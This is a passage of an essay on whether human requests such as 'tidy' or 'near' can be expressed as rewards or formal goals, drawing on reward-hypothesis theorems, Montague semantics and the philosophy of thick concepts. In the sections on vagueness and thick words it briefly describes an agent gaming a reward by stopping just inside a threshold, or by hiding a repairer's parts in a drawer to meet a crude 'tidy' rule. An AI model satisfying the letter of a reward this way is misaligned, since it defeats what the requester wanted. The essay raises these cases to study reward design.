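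Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as one that can depend on the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what each action leads to. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward matches the modal reward's ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function makes no difference to how policies are ranked. For any one flat, a designer could list the places from which the robot can get back and penalise all the others, but she would need a new list for every new flat. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a non-modal task can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of them.

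Computation tree logic (CTL) removes this limit. Its formulas are about the branching tree of things that could happen, where LTL's are about the single course of events that does. The request becomes

on every path, at every step, there is some path that leads back to the start

which is true in the flat whose door opens from inside and false in the other. To check it, though, a program needs to know the rules of the environment. A simulator has them, but a robot in an unfamiliar cellar may have to find out. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal instructions could still be worth the trouble, because an agent that keeps away from places where something could easily go wrong has some protection against mistakes in the simulator it trained in.

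### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues settled all 289 ordered pairs among their 17 formalisms. There is no simple ladder from weak to strong. Five of the formalisms can each express something that the other four cannot:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A request that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a formula is true | "Never enter the bedroom" |
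| Reward machines | The expected discounted total of a reward with finite memory | "Touch the blue floor, then lift the sphere, and be quick" |
| Limit average reward | The average reward per step in the long run | "Keep the flat warm, never mind the first day" |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected total | "Succeed at least half the time; more is no better" |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | The expected total, minus a penalty that depends on how the agent distributes its choices | "Be unpredictable about which door you use" |

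The requests are illustrations, not the cases from their proofs. Each way of scoring also has a limitation. An LTL formula is either true or false, so when nothing is random it can't rank three policies as good, better and best. Limit average reward ignores anything that affects rewards only early on, so it can't express "say hello when you arrive".

One of the most expressive formalisms on the list ranks every policy directly. It can express everything by definition, but the user has to supply the whole ranking. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state, although Subramani and colleagues expect many of the results to hold for policies with memory too.

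Their comparison also lets the designer choose a new objective for each environment. Under this definition, by Skalse and Abate's theorem, an ordinary Markov reward counts as able to express "stay able to return". The definition is reasonable for comparing formalisms, but too weak for somebody who wants one instruction to work in every flat.

### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers hold that rewards can express far more than these results suggest. According to the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They take a goal to be a preference among histories, and among gambles over histories.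 A Markov reward can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
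- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility u whose expected value matches the preferences. The last one ensures that the reward needs no memory. In symbols,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

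The request about the two doors violates it. The robot should come back through whichever door it didn't leave by, so its choice of exit reverses which return is better. But γ(t) is never negative, so an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues explain one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples this way. They reject another because it ranks two policies differently even though the policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and so lead to identical outcomes.

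It is rational to want the robot to use both doors, but that goal violates temporal γ-indifference, so the reward needs memory. Completeness is more contentious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects that a reward forces people to compare things they may have no way to compare, such as happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, Bowling and colleagues need only the first four axioms. The reward at each step can then be the amount by which that step raises u. This supports the reward hypothesis for any request whose satisfaction condition depends only on the history. If u is 1 for histories that fulfil the request and 0 for the rest, and we prefer whatever makes fulfilment more likely, the four axioms hold, so a reward exists. But this reward contains the satisfaction condition itself,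 so somebody still has to write a program that computes it. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute a reward of this kind.

The request to stay able to return is still a problem, because Bowling and colleagues assume that goals concern only histories, not the environment itself. But they let the designer observe more than the agent does. If she can see the lock on the cellar door, the two histories differ and she can reward them differently.

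Recent work has mostly extended this picture. For example, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses reward machines with probabilistic moves for certain objectives about infinite runs. Abel and Ho describe a 2025 extension by Ávila Pires and colleagues that covers goals such as keeping a total within a given range. They also argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences among policies that the rewards produce together.

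But all of these results start from facts that somebody has already defined. The reward machine and the LTL formula for the table both need a program that computes *clear* at every step. If we replace *clear* with *tidy*, the formula and the machine keep the same structure and every theorem still applies, but we have no program that can decide whether a table is tidy.

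## What "no finite grammar can express it" can mean

Nobody has a program that can decide whether a table is tidy, which may suggest that no finite grammar could express "tidy", or much else that people ask for. The Interactive Agents Group came close to making this claim in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. It gave participants 24 loose prompts, such as to ask the other player to bring something, and up to ten modifiers, such as to refer to objects by colour. The participants turned these into 320,144 different instructions, with a nuance and ambiguity that the group considered "impossible to define programmatically".

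"Finite" could describe the number of formulas, the number of cases, the vocabulary, or the program that does the checking. Whether the claim is true depends on which is meant.

### Counting formulas and sentences

A grammar with finitely many words and rules usually generates infinitely many formulas. For example, if joining two formulas with AND always gives another formula, you can keep joining the results forever. Logicians call rules that apply to their own output recursive. *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (2026) describes how the linguist Noam Chomsky used recursion in 1965 to explain how a language can "make infinite use of finite means", a phrase he took from Humboldt.

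A longer formula doesn't necessarily express a new goal. In XLand, "see a purple sphere or don't see one" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one" are different formulas for the same goal, as Stooke and colleagues point out, because both reward every state. With a fixed list of predicates and only AND, OR and NOT, there are infinitely many formulas but finitely many goals. Adding the NEXT operator from linear temporal logic makes the number of goals infinite, because NEXT clear, NEXT NEXT clear and so on each refer to a different moment.

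Even a finite number of goals can exceed the number of sentences people can use. The group's recordings have a vocabulary of about 550 words, and the longest instruction has 29. There are about 3 × 10⁷⁹ strings of up to 29 of those words, including the meaningless ones. Ten independent yes/no predicates give 2¹⁰²⁴ different goals, or about 10³⁰⁸. This hardly makes the predicates a better language for requests, because if none of them is about aeroplanes, none of those goals is "lift the aeroplane".

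If length is unlimited, there are as many formulas as English sentences, because one can list either by length, and alphabetically within each length, so that every item gets a number. Mathematicians call such a collection countable. In *Could there be more than a countably infinite number of propositions?*, the philosopher Jasper Reid (2009) supposes that there could be uncountably many sentences if some were infinitely long, but sees little use for those in communication. *Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) disputes the usual argument that there are infinitely many English sentences. One can keep adding to "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", and nobody can say exactly where it stops being English. But this may only mean that being an English sentence is a matter of degree.

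A counting argument does show that some satisfaction conditions have no formula. Number the formulas φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and suppose that there are infinitely many cases, c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. Now define a condition D by

D(cₙ) = 1 − φₙ(cₙ).

D differs from the first formula on the first case, from the second on the second case, and so on, so no formula on the list expresses it. But the same construction works on a list of English sentences, as long as each has a fixed meaning, so the argument gives no reason to think that English can express more than a formal language can.

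The meaning of an English sentence can depend on the context, though. Someone can hold up a stick and say, "Cut the shelf as long as this." Each possible length makes this a different request, and lengths, as real numbers, are uncountable. Hofweber (2005) notes in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* that English has a term for every natural number, but that a statement about all real numbers can't be spelled out case by case in the same way. The speaker doesn't need a name for the length, because the stick supplies it. So the same sentence can make any of uncountably many requests, depending on when and where someone says it.

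Formulas can also contain terms whose reference depends on the situation. In length(shelf) = length(x), x could stand for whatever the speaker is holding up, just as "me" in XLand stands for whichever player has the goal. In *Universal grammar* (1970), the logician Richard Montague handled words like "I" and "this" by making meaning depend on both a possible world and a context of use. But somebody still has to write a program that works out from the context what the speaker is pointing at.

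### A table of every history

Suppose a program records ten yes/no facts about the flat at each of five moments. That makes fifty yes/no entries, and so

2⁵⁰ = 1,125,899,906,842,624

possible histories, or about 10¹⁵. If the speaker's verdict on each history is fixed, a table of her verdicts expresses her request exactly. So does a formula with one alternative for each history she accepts. It makes no difference how subtle her idea of tidiness is, provided that her verdict depends only on those ten facts at those five moments. Over finitely many histories, then, no fixed yes/no verdict on the recorded facts is inexpressible.

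A computer could store this table, which would take up about 141 terabytes at one bit per history. But a person giving one verdict a second, day and night, would need 36 million years to fill it in. Ten facts at five moments is also a very small case. XLand has 212 predicates and 900 time steps, so the number of histories could have more than 57,000 digits, and no computer could store a table of that size.

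For many requests, a short formula can replace the table because it covers many histories at once. If *bedroom* is one of the ten facts, ALWAYS NOT bedroom picks out 2⁴⁵ histories, about 35 trillion. But most possible tables can't be shortened this way. An alphabet of 32 symbols gives 2^(5L) strings of length L, and there are 2^(2⁵⁰) tables, so L must be about 2⁵⁰/5, or 225 trillion symbols, for every table to have its own string. Almost every table therefore needs a formula nearly that long.

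The tables for human requests are presumably not typical. A speaker who is shown any one of the histories can say fairly quickly whether she would have been happy with it, and whatever she uses to decide has to fit in her head. So some rule much shorter than the table probably gives nearly the same verdicts, though she may have no idea what the rule is.

### Every vocabulary or one request

A fixed vocabulary imposes a logical limit, as the indistinguishability test showed for the sphere in front of the gap. But the limit is specific to that vocabulary, and adding a predicate for blocked gaps would have removed it.

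The following two claims are easy to confuse:

- For every finite vocabulary of physical predicates, there is some request it cannot express.
- There is some request that no finite vocabulary can express.

It is plausible that for every finite grammar there is some request it can't express, because a finite list of physical tests always gives the same results for some situations that differ, and somebody might care about the difference. It doesn't follow that there is a single request that no finite grammar can express. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

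In fact, the lower claim is false if anything may count as a predicate. We can add a predicate "the requester is satisfied", or *satisfied* for short, and define it as true in exactly the cases in which the request has been fulfilled. The formula *satisfied* then expresses the request, and the same word will serve for every other request too. (It can't mean that the requester feels pleased. She may feel pleased because she hasn't yet found the plate in the bin.)

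The word "true" is convenient in a similar way. In Hofweber's example, someone who believes a witness but can't remember the testimony can say, "Everything Jones said during the trial is true." If he could remember it, he could repeat it instead. A juror who missed the trial would learn from this remark that Jones was reliable, but not what happened. Similarly, a robot whose goal is *satisfied* has to do what the speaker asked, but the formula doesn't specify what that was.

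A program must also be able to check the predicates of a goal grammar. To check *near*, XLand's program measures a distance. To check *satisfied*, a program could apply a rule that somebody wrote beforehand, but then that rule is the formula we were looking for. Otherwise it has to wait for the requester's answer or predict it from verdicts that people have given before. Adding *satisfied* to the grammar makes every request expressible, but the whole difficulty is then in computing that predicate.

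### The learned model as a finite program

A learned reward model is a program that consists of a fixed list of numbers, each stored to a fixed precision, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. If its output is correct in every case considered, then it is a finite program that expresses the request.

For some networks, researchers have worked out which formulas they correspond to. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Its numbers have fixed precision, and each position in a sequence can draw only on earlier positions. They proved that it can recognise exactly the patterns that linear temporal logic can express with a single temporal operator, "p was true at some earlier point". Transformers they trained on patterns in this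 class were perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training, while those trained on other patterns consistently made mistakes.

A learned model can therefore be weaker than a rule somebody writes by hand. The class leaves out any pattern that a machine can track only by returning to an internal state it has left. The reward machine for the table returns to states in this way, moving from Waiting to Ready when the table is clear and back to Waiting if the robot piles the post on it. By Li and Cotterell's theorem, if this can happen any number of times, no transformer of their basic kind can always tell whether the table was clear just before the mother arrived. If the evening has a maximum length, such a transformer can, because there are only finitely many possible histories to classify.

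*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) lets a transformer's numerical precision grow logarithmically with the length of the input. It translates such transformers into first-order logic with an extra quantifier that means "for at least half". This logic can express "most of the cups are on the shelf" as the negation of "at least half of the cups are off the shelf".

Once trained, a reward model is as fixed as a scripted reward, and it too can be written as a formula. For a real model, that formula would be very hard to read. If the model takes video as input, the formula's basic predicates describe the colours of pixels, not cups and shelves. Programmers state a scripted rule in advance, whereas a learned rule is derived from people's verdicts on examples without anyone stating it.

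This leaves the claim that, for some requests, nobody can state an adequate rule in advance, so whoever trains the agent has to consult people's judgements or learn from them. The Interactive Agents Group faced this problem with "useful".

I think this limit is practical rather than logical, at least where the verdicts are fixed. If a suitable rule exists, "impossible" only means that nobody has managed to write it yet. But writing it takes information as well as patience and talent. The ten facts about the flat don't determine which histories this speaker would accept, and her neighbour might accept different ones. A programmer with unlimited computing power could list all 10¹⁵ histories and still not know which to mark "yes". He has to get that from people, and if they can't put it into a rule, he needs their verdicts.

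How much people can put into rules is an empirical question, and the answer may change. Software could propose a rule, show the speaker cases where its verdict is doubtful, and revise it until she is content. Even that wouldn't work for some requests. Someone who says "Paint the hall a colour I'll like" may not know what she likes until she sees it on the wall. If no verdict exists beforehand, the argument from the table doesn't apply, and somebody has to ask her.

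### Montague on English and logic

It makes sense to look for the limit in how people arrive at a rule, even though English and logic look like very different kinds of language. Montague opened his paper by denying that there is any "important theoretical difference" between them. He meant that one mathematically precise theory could cover the grammar and meaning of both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), he was not ignoring the obvious differences, such as that nobody designed English.

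Montague had not always thought so. In a 1964 textbook, he and Don Kalish wrote that a systematic study of the logic of ordinary English would be extremely laborious or impossible, and that they wouldn't find it rewarding anyway. *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* traces his change of mind to a seminar on Quine and Chomsky that he taught in Amsterdam in early 1966. In August 1967, he told a symposium that he deplored the distinction between formal and informal languages.

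In Montague's theory, a language has basic expressions and operations that build larger expressions out of them. An interpretation gives each basic expression a meaning, and pairs each building operation F with an operation G on meanings, so that

meaning of F(a, b) = G(meaning of a, meaning of b).

The meanings of the basic expressions, together with the operations G, determine the meaning of every other expression. For example, let "clean" mean the set of clean things and "dry" the set of dry things. The operation for "and" takes what the two sets have in common, so "clean and dry" means the set of things that are both. It follows that a clean and dry plate is clean.

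"Put every cup on a shelf" could mean that each cup should go on some shelf or other, or that one shelf should hold them all. Anyone turning this request into a formula has to choose one of these meanings, and Montague's method shows exactly what the choice is. He treated a similar ambiguity, in sentences like "Every man loves a woman", by building the sentence in two ways, each with its own meaning. He was mainly concerned with statements, but he also suggested how to extend the theory to imperatives.

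Applied to "tidy and clean", the same operation for "and" gives the things that are both tidy and clean, but the theory takes as given which things are tidy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015), the logician Alfred Tarski, Montague's teacher, saw no need to represent the difference in meaning between "dog" and "run". Some of Montague's followers held that describing such differences was a job for dictionaries.

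Montague did constrain some word meanings with "meaning postulates", such as the rule that no bachelor is married. Richmond Thomason, who had worked in Montague's framework himself, showed how little this achieves in *Knowledge representation and knowledge of words* (1991). A postulate for "see" can guarantee that if Bill saw someone kiss Margaret, then someone kissed her. But the same is true of "hear", "remember" and "prove", so the postulate doesn't define seeing. Thomason thought that the logic could fully characterise only a few words, such as "and". Definitions are possible in mathematics because it builds long chains of exceptionless reasoning on a few basic notions. Everyday concepts are numerous and only loosely connected, and a person needs to know a great deal to understand even "birthday party".

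A postulate that nothing tidy is a mess would be true on anyone's standard of tidiness, so it would not help a robot decide whether to move the newspaper. Montague may well be right that English and XLand's language build complex meanings out of simple ones in the same way. For training an agent, the important difference is that XLand's designers wrote a program for each basic relation, and nobody has written one for "tidy".

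English, by contrast, can in principle state any formula a goal grammar can, because somebody can always explain the predicates and read out the ANDs and ORs. For example, the goal near(purple sphere, yellow cube) AND NOT on(purple sphere, white floor) becomes "the purple sphere is within a metre of the yellow cube and isn't on the white floor". Longer formulas need some care to show where the brackets go, and a table with 10¹⁵ rows would take longer than a lifetime to read out.

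Formulas are useful because a computer can check them with little computation and always gets the same result for the same state. Stooke and colleagues' agent trained on 700,000 games of 900 steps each. Even if it played each game only once, the program had to check the goal 630 million times. A person making one check per second without a break would need about twenty years.

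## Vague and evaluative words: "near", "tidy", "fair"

"Near" and "tidy" are both vague, since there is no exact point at which a ball stops being near a box or a table becomes untidy. XLand nevertheless has a program for *near*, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the lack of one for "tidy". Unlike "near", "tidy" also expresses approval of the thing it describes.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases with no sharp line around them. It is evaluative if applying it involves judging something good or bad in some respect. "Near", "tall" and "handful" are vague but not evaluative. "Fair" can be evaluative without being vague. If twins have equal claims to ten sweets, five each is fair and any other split is unfair, so no split is borderline. "Tidy" is both vague and evaluative, so writing a formula for it involves two separate difficulties.

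### Close to the box

DeepMind's request "Put the ball close to the box" seems to match XLand's near(ball, box), which is true when the gap is at most a metre, except when the ball ends up inside the box. In that case near(ball, box) is still true, but the speaker wants the ball beside the box. She has no doubt about this, so the mismatch isn't due to vagueness, and a programmer can fix it by adding NOT in(ball, box).

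Defining "near" as within a metre also fails for most things. An earring a metre from its case is not near it, but a bus stop ten metres from a school is near the school. The right distance depends on the speaker's purpose too. If someone says "Put the bucket near the radiator" because a valve is dripping, she wants the bucket within a few centimetres of the pipe. If she only wants it handy for the plumber, a metre away will do. A robot that leaves the bucket 80 centimetres away has done what she asked in the second case but not the first, although the bucket and the radiator are in the same positions in both.

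The vagueness itself shows up in the sorites, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. It has two premises:

- A ball that touches the box is close to it.
- If a ball is close to the box, it would still be close one millimetre further away.

If a ball that is near a box is still near it after being moved one millimetre further away, then repeating the step leads to the conclusion that the ball is near the box at ten metres. XLand's formula avoids this by setting a cutoff, so that the ball is near at 1,000 millimetres but not at 1,001. This is logical, but no speaker would recognise that cutoff as part of what she means by "near".

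It does less damage than one might expect. A formula expresses a request if it gives the speaker's verdict in every case considered, and in borderline cases she may have no verdict to match. If she would accept any gap up to 60 centimetres and reject any gap over two metres, then every threshold in between agrees with all the verdicts she has. (The edges of the borderline region are blurred too, so a careful programmer keeps some distance from them.)

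Training makes the threshold harder to choose. XLand's reward is the same at 99 centimetres as at ten, so an agent has no reason to move the ball closer once it is within a metre, and it will tend to stop just where the speaker starts to doubt that the ball is "near". A threshold of 50 centimetres avoids this because the ball is then clearly near in every rewarded case. For the same reason, "Keep the ball away from the box" would need a threshold of two metres or more. A programmer therefore needs two thresholds for the single word "near", one for requesting it and another for forbidding it.

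### Umbrellas, jugs and ping-pong balls

People go by more than distance and direction when they use spatial words. In *The Interplay between Geometry and Function*, Coventry, Prat-Sala and Richards (2001) showed 38 students pictures of people protecting themselves from falling things, such as a man with an umbrella. He held it straight above him or at an angle of 45° or 90°. The rain fell on the umbrella, fell on the man, or was absent. The students rated sentences like "The umbrella is over the man" from 1 (totally inappropriate) to 7 (totally appropriate).

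As any geometric account would predict, the average rating fell with the angle, from 4.16 with the umbrella straight overhead to 3.77 at 45° and 2.27 at 90°. But ratings also depended on the rain, averaging 3.81 when the umbrella kept the man dry, 3.53 when there was no rain, and 2.87 when he got wet. Getting wet lowered the ratings even when the umbrella was straight overhead. Ratings for "over" and "under" depended more on whether the umbrella kept the man dry, and those for "above" and "below" more on the angle. In a second experiment, where some of the men sheltered under a suitcase, ratings were lower overall, but the rain had much the same effect.

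"In" behaves similarly. In *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers*, Coventry, Cangelosi and colleagues summarise studies in which people looked at ping-pong balls piled high in a container, often with a string attached to the top ball. The more likely other people thought the ball was to stay put if the container moved, the better "in" seemed to fit. People were also less willing to call something "in" a jug than "in" a bowl when it sat on a heap of other solid things, because jugs are for liquids. Coventry and colleagues report from earlier work that adding water to the jug made people even less willing, while adding it to the bowl made no difference.

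Coventry and Garrod's *Saying, Seeing and Acting* builds these findings into a theory that people combine geometry with what they know about how objects interact. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* proposes a purely geometric alternative, in which words like "near" and "in" pick out convex regions. A region is convex if every point between two of its points also belongs to it. Measured in straight lines, a region surrounding the box isn't convex, because the inside of the box lies between the region's left and right sides. But if we describe points by their distance and angle from the centre of the box, the region is convex and the inside no longer lies between its parts. Geometry alone can therefore exclude the ball in the box, but it can't explain why it matters whether the man is getting wet, since his umbrella is in the same place either way.

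A formal language can still express spatial words, but its predicates have to cover more than positions. A simulator can compute whether rain lands on a man, and it can test whether a pear is "in" a bowl by lifting the bowl in a copy of the scene and checking whether the pear comes too. The difficulty is that there are many different things to cover. *Bivs, Space and 'In'* observes that a crack in a jar, a bird in a tree and a bulb in a socket have no single visual feature in common.

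### Degrees, fitted thresholds and comparison classes

One way to handle vagueness is to let predicates take values between 0 and 1. For example, near(ball, box) could be 1 up to 50 centimetres and fall steadily to 0 at two metres, which makes it 0.6 at 1.1 metres. XLand's scoring rule would work unchanged, because it already takes the lowest value within each option and the highest among the options. The sorites also becomes easier to understand, because each extra millimetre lowers the value by at most 1/1,500. "One millimetre makes no difference" is therefore very nearly true, but 1,500 of them can lower the value from 1 to 0.

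There are still sharp lines, such as the exact point at which the ball stops being fully near, and no speaker would recognise those either. When rewards are added up over time, ignoring discounting, a ball that is half-near for a hundred steps earns as much as one that is fully near for fifty. Nobody who says "close to the box" has agreed to treat the two as equal. Speakers also don't usually want the ball as close as possible, but without the flat stretch up to 50 centimetres, an agent would do best by pushing it against the box or into it.

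The numbers could instead come from people. We might show a hundred people a ball at various distances and put the threshold where half of them say "close". Coventry and colleagues collected ratings of "over", "under", "above" and "below" for 216 scenes in which a container such as a teapot pours liquid towards a plate, dish or bowl. They trained a neural network to reproduce the average ratings, keeping back 21 scenes as a test. The network also predicts where the liquid will go. People seem to do this too, since the liquid's path affected their ratings even when they saw only the start of the pouring.

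This improves on a hand-picked threshold because it accounts for function as well as geometry. But it answers the objection to scripts by replacing part of the script with a small learned model. Average ratings can also hide disagreement. A score of 5 on the nine-point scale could mean that everyone found the sentence middling, or that half gave it 1 and half gave it 9.

A third approach lets the threshold depend on the objects being compared. "Near" might mean "no further away than the reference object is wide", which gives half a metre for a box and ten metres for a house. Adjectives often need something similar. *Systematic Uses of Context* contrasts "red bowl", where one can find the red things and the bowls separately and take the overlap, with "good", whose meaning depends on the noun. "Clean" works like "good", since a floor that is clean for a kitchen would be filthy for an operating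 theatre.

A formula can look up the noun in a table of standards, but the right standard also depends on the purpose. Someone may want a bucket near a radiator to catch drips or just to have it handy, and the words "bucket" and "radiator" are the same either way. The programmer can give *near* another argument for the purpose, but then a program has to work out the purpose from the situation. For a known room and a known purpose, a distance and a few exclusions can still come close enough to what most people mean. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) used scripts of this kind to check requests to put one object next to another. It found them quick but brittle, and they sometimes marked human players as failing when they had done as they were told.

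### Thick words and the shapelessness argument

A threshold doesn't help with "tidy" until we know what to measure. Philosophers call such words "thick". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin terms like "right", "bad" and "ought" with thick ones like "kind", "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel". Roughly, a thick word describes as well as evaluates. We learn much more about what somebody did from hearing it called "cruel" than from hearing it called "bad". Similarly, calling a table "tidy" praises it for how the things on it are arranged.

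A well-known line of argument holds that nobody can say in non-evaluative words what such terms apply to. It comes largely from the philosopher John McDowell, and one can set it out like this:

1. Whether an act is kind depends on ordinary facts about it. If two acts agree in all those facts, they can't differ in kindness.
2. Which facts matter, and whether they count for or against, varies without limit from case to case.
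3. Any rule in non-evaluative words will therefore meet cases in which following it mechanically gives the wrong verdict.
4. People who understand "kind" can nevertheless judge such cases, because they see the point of calling an act kind.
5. So there is nothing that all and only kind acts have in common, except what we can describe with "kind" or other evaluative words.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an example from Simon Kirchin of how the facts that make an act kind can vary. Refusing a child chocolate may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate may be kinder despite that risk. The conclusion that kind acts have no non-evaluative "shape" is known as shapelessness.

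McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, thinks it quite implausible that anyone could write down an adult moral outlook as a set of rules. He argues that however subtle the rules are, some cases will arise where they seem wrong to their own author, even though she hasn't changed her mind. This is more a confident prediction than a proof. He spends most of his effort answering the objection that a person who applies a word consistently must be following some rule, whether or not she can state it.

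McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both our understanding of "add 2" and his. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, our confidence that others will go on as we do rests on shared human responses, not on a mechanism in the mind that guarantees it. If he is right, resting on shared responses is not a defect peculiar to the word "kind".

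Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. He points out that the rule-following example may show that the meaning of a word like "kind" contains no non-evaluative rule, but that the acts it correctly applies to could still have something non-evaluative in common. For example, a utilitarian can hold that right acts are those that produce the most happiness without claiming that this is what "right" means. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative terms may be shapeless for all we know.

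### Two tables

Suppose two tables hold identical watch parts and tools, arranged in the same way, with the parts in rows on a cloth. One table belongs to a watch repairer who is halfway through a job and has laid the parts out in the order she removed them. The other is the only table in a family's flat. The father has given up watch repair, and the family needs the table for dinner. A robot asked to tidy the table should leave the repairer's as it is, because it is already tidy, but clear the family's.

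A grammar with predicates only for where things are gives the two tables the same description, so by the indistinguishability test no formula in it expresses "the table is tidy". The failure doesn't establish shapelessness, because the tables differ in non-evaluative ways too. Somebody used the repairer's parts this morning and will use them again this afternoon. We can add a predicate for things in current use and try

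for every x on the table, in_use(x).

This formula accepts the repairer's table and rejects the family's. Suppose she then puts a half-eaten sandwich among the parts. The sandwich is in use, but the table is no longer tidy. If we exclude food, the formula rejects the family's table at dinner. If we allow food only at mealtimes, it accepts the repairer's table when she eats lunch among the watch parts. Each correction is easy to write in non-evaluative terms but misses something else.

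Defining a tidy table as one where everything is where it should be handles all these cases, but "should" is as evaluative as "tidy", and no program can check it. Believers in shapelessness predict that every successful short definition will contain an evaluative word. A few failed attempts to avoid such words can't confirm this prediction, because the next attempt might succeed.

Even if "tidy" is shapeless, a long enough list of alternatives can match the speaker's verdicts over finitely many cases, as long as the grammar records the facts those verdicts depend on. Such a list isn't a "shape" in the philosophers' sense, because the things it picks out needn't be really similar. Shapelessness would make it hard to extend the list to new cases. A programmer who had listed a thousand tidy tables would then have no guide to judging the next one unless he understood why people care about tidiness.

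### The argument from finite learners

People can judge the thousand-and-first table without trouble, and *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) builds the strongest reply to shapelessness on this fact. As *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) reconstructs the argument, we learned words like "kind" from a limited number of examples, yet we apply them fairly consistently to new cases. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common that we learned to recognise, though it may be enormously complicated and take the form of a long list of alternatives joined by "or". If they had nothing in common, our consistency would be a mystery.

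Varying the facts then seems to support the other side. Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe someone who judges an act wrong when she learns that it broke a promise. She changes her mind when she learns that it saved a life, and changes it back when she learns that many more people died as a result. Each fact that changes her judgment is non-evaluative.

Tsu is unconvinced and collects four objections. In one, Jay Garfield argues that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and that nobody has stated such a pattern for "game", let alone "kind". But people recognise faces without being able to say how, so they can learn a pattern that is too long to state.

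Two other objections offer different accounts of how we learn. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people recognised robins as birds faster than they recognised penguins as birds, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. John Horty proposes that we learn defaults, such as that birds fly, together with what overrides them. Either may well be right about human psychology, but both accounts still describe patterns, even though they don't require a single common feature. A program can compute both "similar enough to these examples" and "flies, unless it is a penguin", provided that the similarities and exceptions are non-evaluative.

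The remaining, more fundamental objection, which Tsu bases on McDowell, is that kind acts may be united only by how people with a certain way of life respond to them. In Tsu's example, a grown man in colourful clothes dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but an outsider could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why anyone would call them pious.

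Even if that is true, a program might still be possible. The observer's brain is finite, and it reaches a verdict from what she sees and remembers through some series of steps. A program that reproduced those steps would give her verdicts without containing a definition of piety, though it might need to contain a great deal of what she knows about parents and sons. So the argument from finite learners gives a good reason to think that some computable rule matches a competent person's verdicts in the cases she can judge, but no reason to think that the rule is short, that anybody could write it down, or that it uses predicates a programmer already has.

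This counts against scripts but is encouraging for learned models, and it makes a philosophical claim testable. Debbie Roberts, whom Väyrynen quotes, finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to mimic how insiders use an evaluative word without engaging with their evaluations. A learned reward model is close to such an outsider. It is trained on people's verdicts, but afterwards it computes a score from images and dialogue alone. Roberts's claim would look doubtful if the model judged tidiness correctly in homes quite unlike those it was trained on, and more plausible if it succeeded in familiar rooms but failed on the watch repairer's table. An overall success rate doesn't settle this, because it combines results on any evaluative requests with results on requests to lift or count things. A model trained on human writing would be a less clean test, since that writing is full of people's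 evaluations.

Tsu mentions that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and he regards "either jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a shape. The phrase works in a goal grammar, because the alternatives in a goal don't have to resemble each other. The philosophers are asking whether the things a word covers form a natural group, while someone training an agent only needs the right verdicts.

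Evaluative words aren't the only ones that resist definition. Väyrynen argues that "painful" does too, and perhaps even "horse" and "red". "In" seems to be another example, as the cases of cracks, birds and bulbs suggest. XLand's designers avoided the problem for "near" by replacing the English word with a one-metre rule, which was harmless because nearness matters in XLand only for earning points. They could just as easily have written a rule for "tidy", such as allowing nothing but a lamp on the table. But an agent would learn to satisfy that rule by putting the watch repairer's parts in a drawer, which isn't what she means by "tidy".

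### Whose "tidy"?

A rule that perfectly captures one person's use of "tidy" may be wrong for another person. McDowell discusses hard cases, in which two people still disagree about whether a word applies after both have run out of arguments, and one of them can only say, "But don't you see?" If Ana finds a table tidy and Ben doesn't, no formula can match both judgments.

Taking a vote doesn't always help. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem all accept that a room is tidy if and only if the floor and the desk are both clear enough, but have different ideas of "clear enough":

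| | Floor clear enough? | Desk clear enough? | Room tidy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
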